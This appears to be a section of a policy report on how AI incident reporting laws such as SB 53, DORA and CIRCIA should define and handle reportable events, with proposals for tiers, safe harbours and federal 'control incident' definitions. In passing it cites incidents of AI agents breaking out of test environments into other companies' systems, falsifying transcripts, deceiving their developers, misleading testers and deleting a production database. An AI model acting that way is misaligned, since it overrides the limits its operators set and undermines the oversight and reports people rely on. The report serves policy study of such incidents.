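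DORA also requires firms to combine repeated failures with the same root cause if they occur at least twice within six months and would together count as major. Under SB 53, combining incidents would not change the verdict in any of the cases so far, because the three intrusions caused no injuries and sexualised images are not on the law's list, even when there are three million of them. Aggregation is more useful in Europe, where it is arguable whether one altered photograph is reportable, but all the images together clearly were.

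A broader definition of "root cause" would also catch more incidents. Gomez and colleagues would count a shared technical fault, a shared capability or a shared context as a root cause. On a loose reading, every break-in by an AI agent has the same cause, because agents have become good at hacking. A regulator could then combine incidents at companies with nothing else in common.

### Reports from the victim

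A law could require the organisation that suffers the harm to report it, instead of widening the developer's duty. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, does this for American companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology. The duty depends on a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In May 2026, the cybersecurity site Tech Jacks Solutions still described the deadlines of 72 hours for an incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment as proposed.

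CISA's 2024 proposal defines a "substantial cyber incident" by its effects on the victim, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality, a serious effect on the safety of operations or a disruption of business. Nobody has to be injured. Assuming that the companies were covered, this definition would capture a theft of a frontier model's weights once the developer discovered it. It might also capture OpenAI's 2023 break-in, but lawyers could dispute whether losing design details was "substantial".

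The Hugging Face case shows the main advantage. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, so its report would have been due by 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The report would have described a break-in by an unknown attacker. A government that also received reports from developers could have matched the two accounts, which neither company could do alone.

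Victims often can't tell that AI was involved, though, and this approach doesn't capture psychological harm or discrimination. It also covers many companies. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, produce some 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost industry and government 2.6 billion dollars in total, or roughly 12,000 dollars per report.

### What wider reporting would cost

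Those figures don't apply directly to frontier AI. Few companies train frontier models, so even if each filed a report every week, the total would be in the hundreds or low thousands a year, far fewer than if every company that uses an agent had to report.

The staff time a regulator needs depends on how it handles reports. An office that receives 1,000 reports a year and spends three working days on each needs about 14 analysts. If it instead spends half an hour sorting each report and only 30 need the full three days, one analyst can do all the work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, lists sorting incident information among the choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. However, whoever sorts the reports may miss an important one because it looks dull on first reading. The complaint about Bing from a user in India, for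 example, was easy to overlook.

Developers' costs are harder to estimate. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect established firms from smaller rivals. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. The objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which requires engineers and computing power. It is weaker against reporting, because a developer that already knows about a break-in can describe it at little expense, and most small firms are far below SB 53's computing minimum.

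Wider reporting would also gather sensitive information in one place. A good account of a near miss may describe an unfixed way out of a test environment, and a government database of such accounts would be an attractive target. But if everything is kept confidential, other developers can't fix weaknesses they haven't heard about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". That is sensible, although people will disagree about who should be included.

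A wide reporting duty may also lead a developer to run fewer tests, keep shorter logs, have lawyers review findings before engineers write them down, or word a model's instructions so broadly that hardly anything it does counts as disobedience. Matias and Zhang think that New York's law already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend systems that make reporting cheaper and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, so even an honest company may file an inaccurate report.

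Legal exposure is the hardest drawback to reduce. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In a case like the Raine family's lawsuit, the company's lawyers would read every sentence of a report to the government with the trial in mind.

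### Ways to reduce the cost

One option is to replace the single line between reportable and unreportable events with several tiers. Theft of weights, or a model breaking into another organisation, could require a report within a day or two. A less serious event that still harmed someone could require one within 15 days. Near misses could go into a periodic log with a few lines on each. California could add this log to the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send every quarter, which would give the state its first figures on how common near misses are. The 20 visa applications belong in such a log and probably don't need a fuller report.

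Tiers would create more boundaries to argue about, and companies would have a reason to choose the lowest tier. But a wrong classification would do less damage than it does now, because the event would still be reported.

Short first reports help when the facts are unclear. DORA requires a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first, and a final one about a month later. A firm can downgrade an incident that turns out to be less serious. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could say on the first day only that an agent had reached an outside server and that the cause was unknown. Such a report would have suited OpenAI in July 2026, when nobody had yet worked out what the falsified transcripts meant.

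Safe harbours address the fear of lawsuits by shielding reporting companies from some legal consequences. GovAI recommends pilot schemes that reward early and candid reports. IAPS's earlier *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes pairing protection from liability with a financial incentive. Under its voluntary version, developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith.

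A safe harbour could let a company escape the consequences of its worst conduct by reporting it, and could deprive victims of evidence. Both problems are manageable if the law protects the report but not the underlying facts. Under CIRCIA, a plaintiff can't use the report as evidence but can still demand the company's logs and question its engineers. Pilots who report to NASA also lose their protection from penalties if they broke a rule deliberately. A safe harbour with limits like these would keep reporting from adding much to the risk of a lawsuit, though it wouldn't remove that risk. That may be enough to persuade companies that expect the facts to come out anyway.

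### Proposals since July 2026

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to monitoring during training and evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's narrow description of the incidents developers should look for: conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" means nobody would have to prove a loss. OpenAI's proposal uses this wording for a duty to watch for incidents, but legislators could use the same words as a reporting trigger.

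In October, the federal government took a different approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits its operator has set on its task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it.

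Neither text is a reporting threshold. If legislators made them into thresholds and kept the wording, the results would differ considerably:

| Case | OpenAI's wording | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Caught | Caught |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Caught for the frontier models | Arguable: whether the attacks were "uninstructed" |
| Visa applications | Outside scope: no security controls bypassed | Arguable: "significant" |
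| Google's training accident | Outside scope: no third party | Arguable: whether leaving something out is an "action" |
| Replit's deleted database | Outside scope: not in training or evaluation | Caught, if the rule covers agents on sale |
| Claude Code espionage | Outside scope: not in training or evaluation | Outside scope: attackers directed the agent |
| Theft of weights by a hacker | Outside scope: not a model's conduct | Outside scope: not an agent's action |

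OpenAI's wording would capture little beyond the kind of event that had just embarrassed the company. It leaves out models that deceive their own developer. The federal definition captures disobedience better but doesn't cover misuse, so a state that adopted it would still need separate clauses for espionage and stolen weights.

GovAI's other recommendations mostly concern what happens after a report. They include independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, and follow-up to make sure companies fix what failed. The EU received a notice about Hugging Face, but its rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, and a wider threshold would not have changed that. *Trust but Verify*, which is more general on incidents,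 says California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones. It also warns that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed.

California has moved furthest towards new legislation. In his order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked a state agency to advise on redefining critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier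 Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

If a definition is written to cover recent incidents, those incidents can no longer fairly test it, although nobody can then say that the law would have missed them. A clause fitted to the incidents of summer 2026 will catch agents that break out of tests and into other companies' systems. Legislators would learn more by also trying it on cases they did not have in mind, such as the GPT-4o update or a quiet theft of weights, and on a few hundred routine faults that nobody wants reported.
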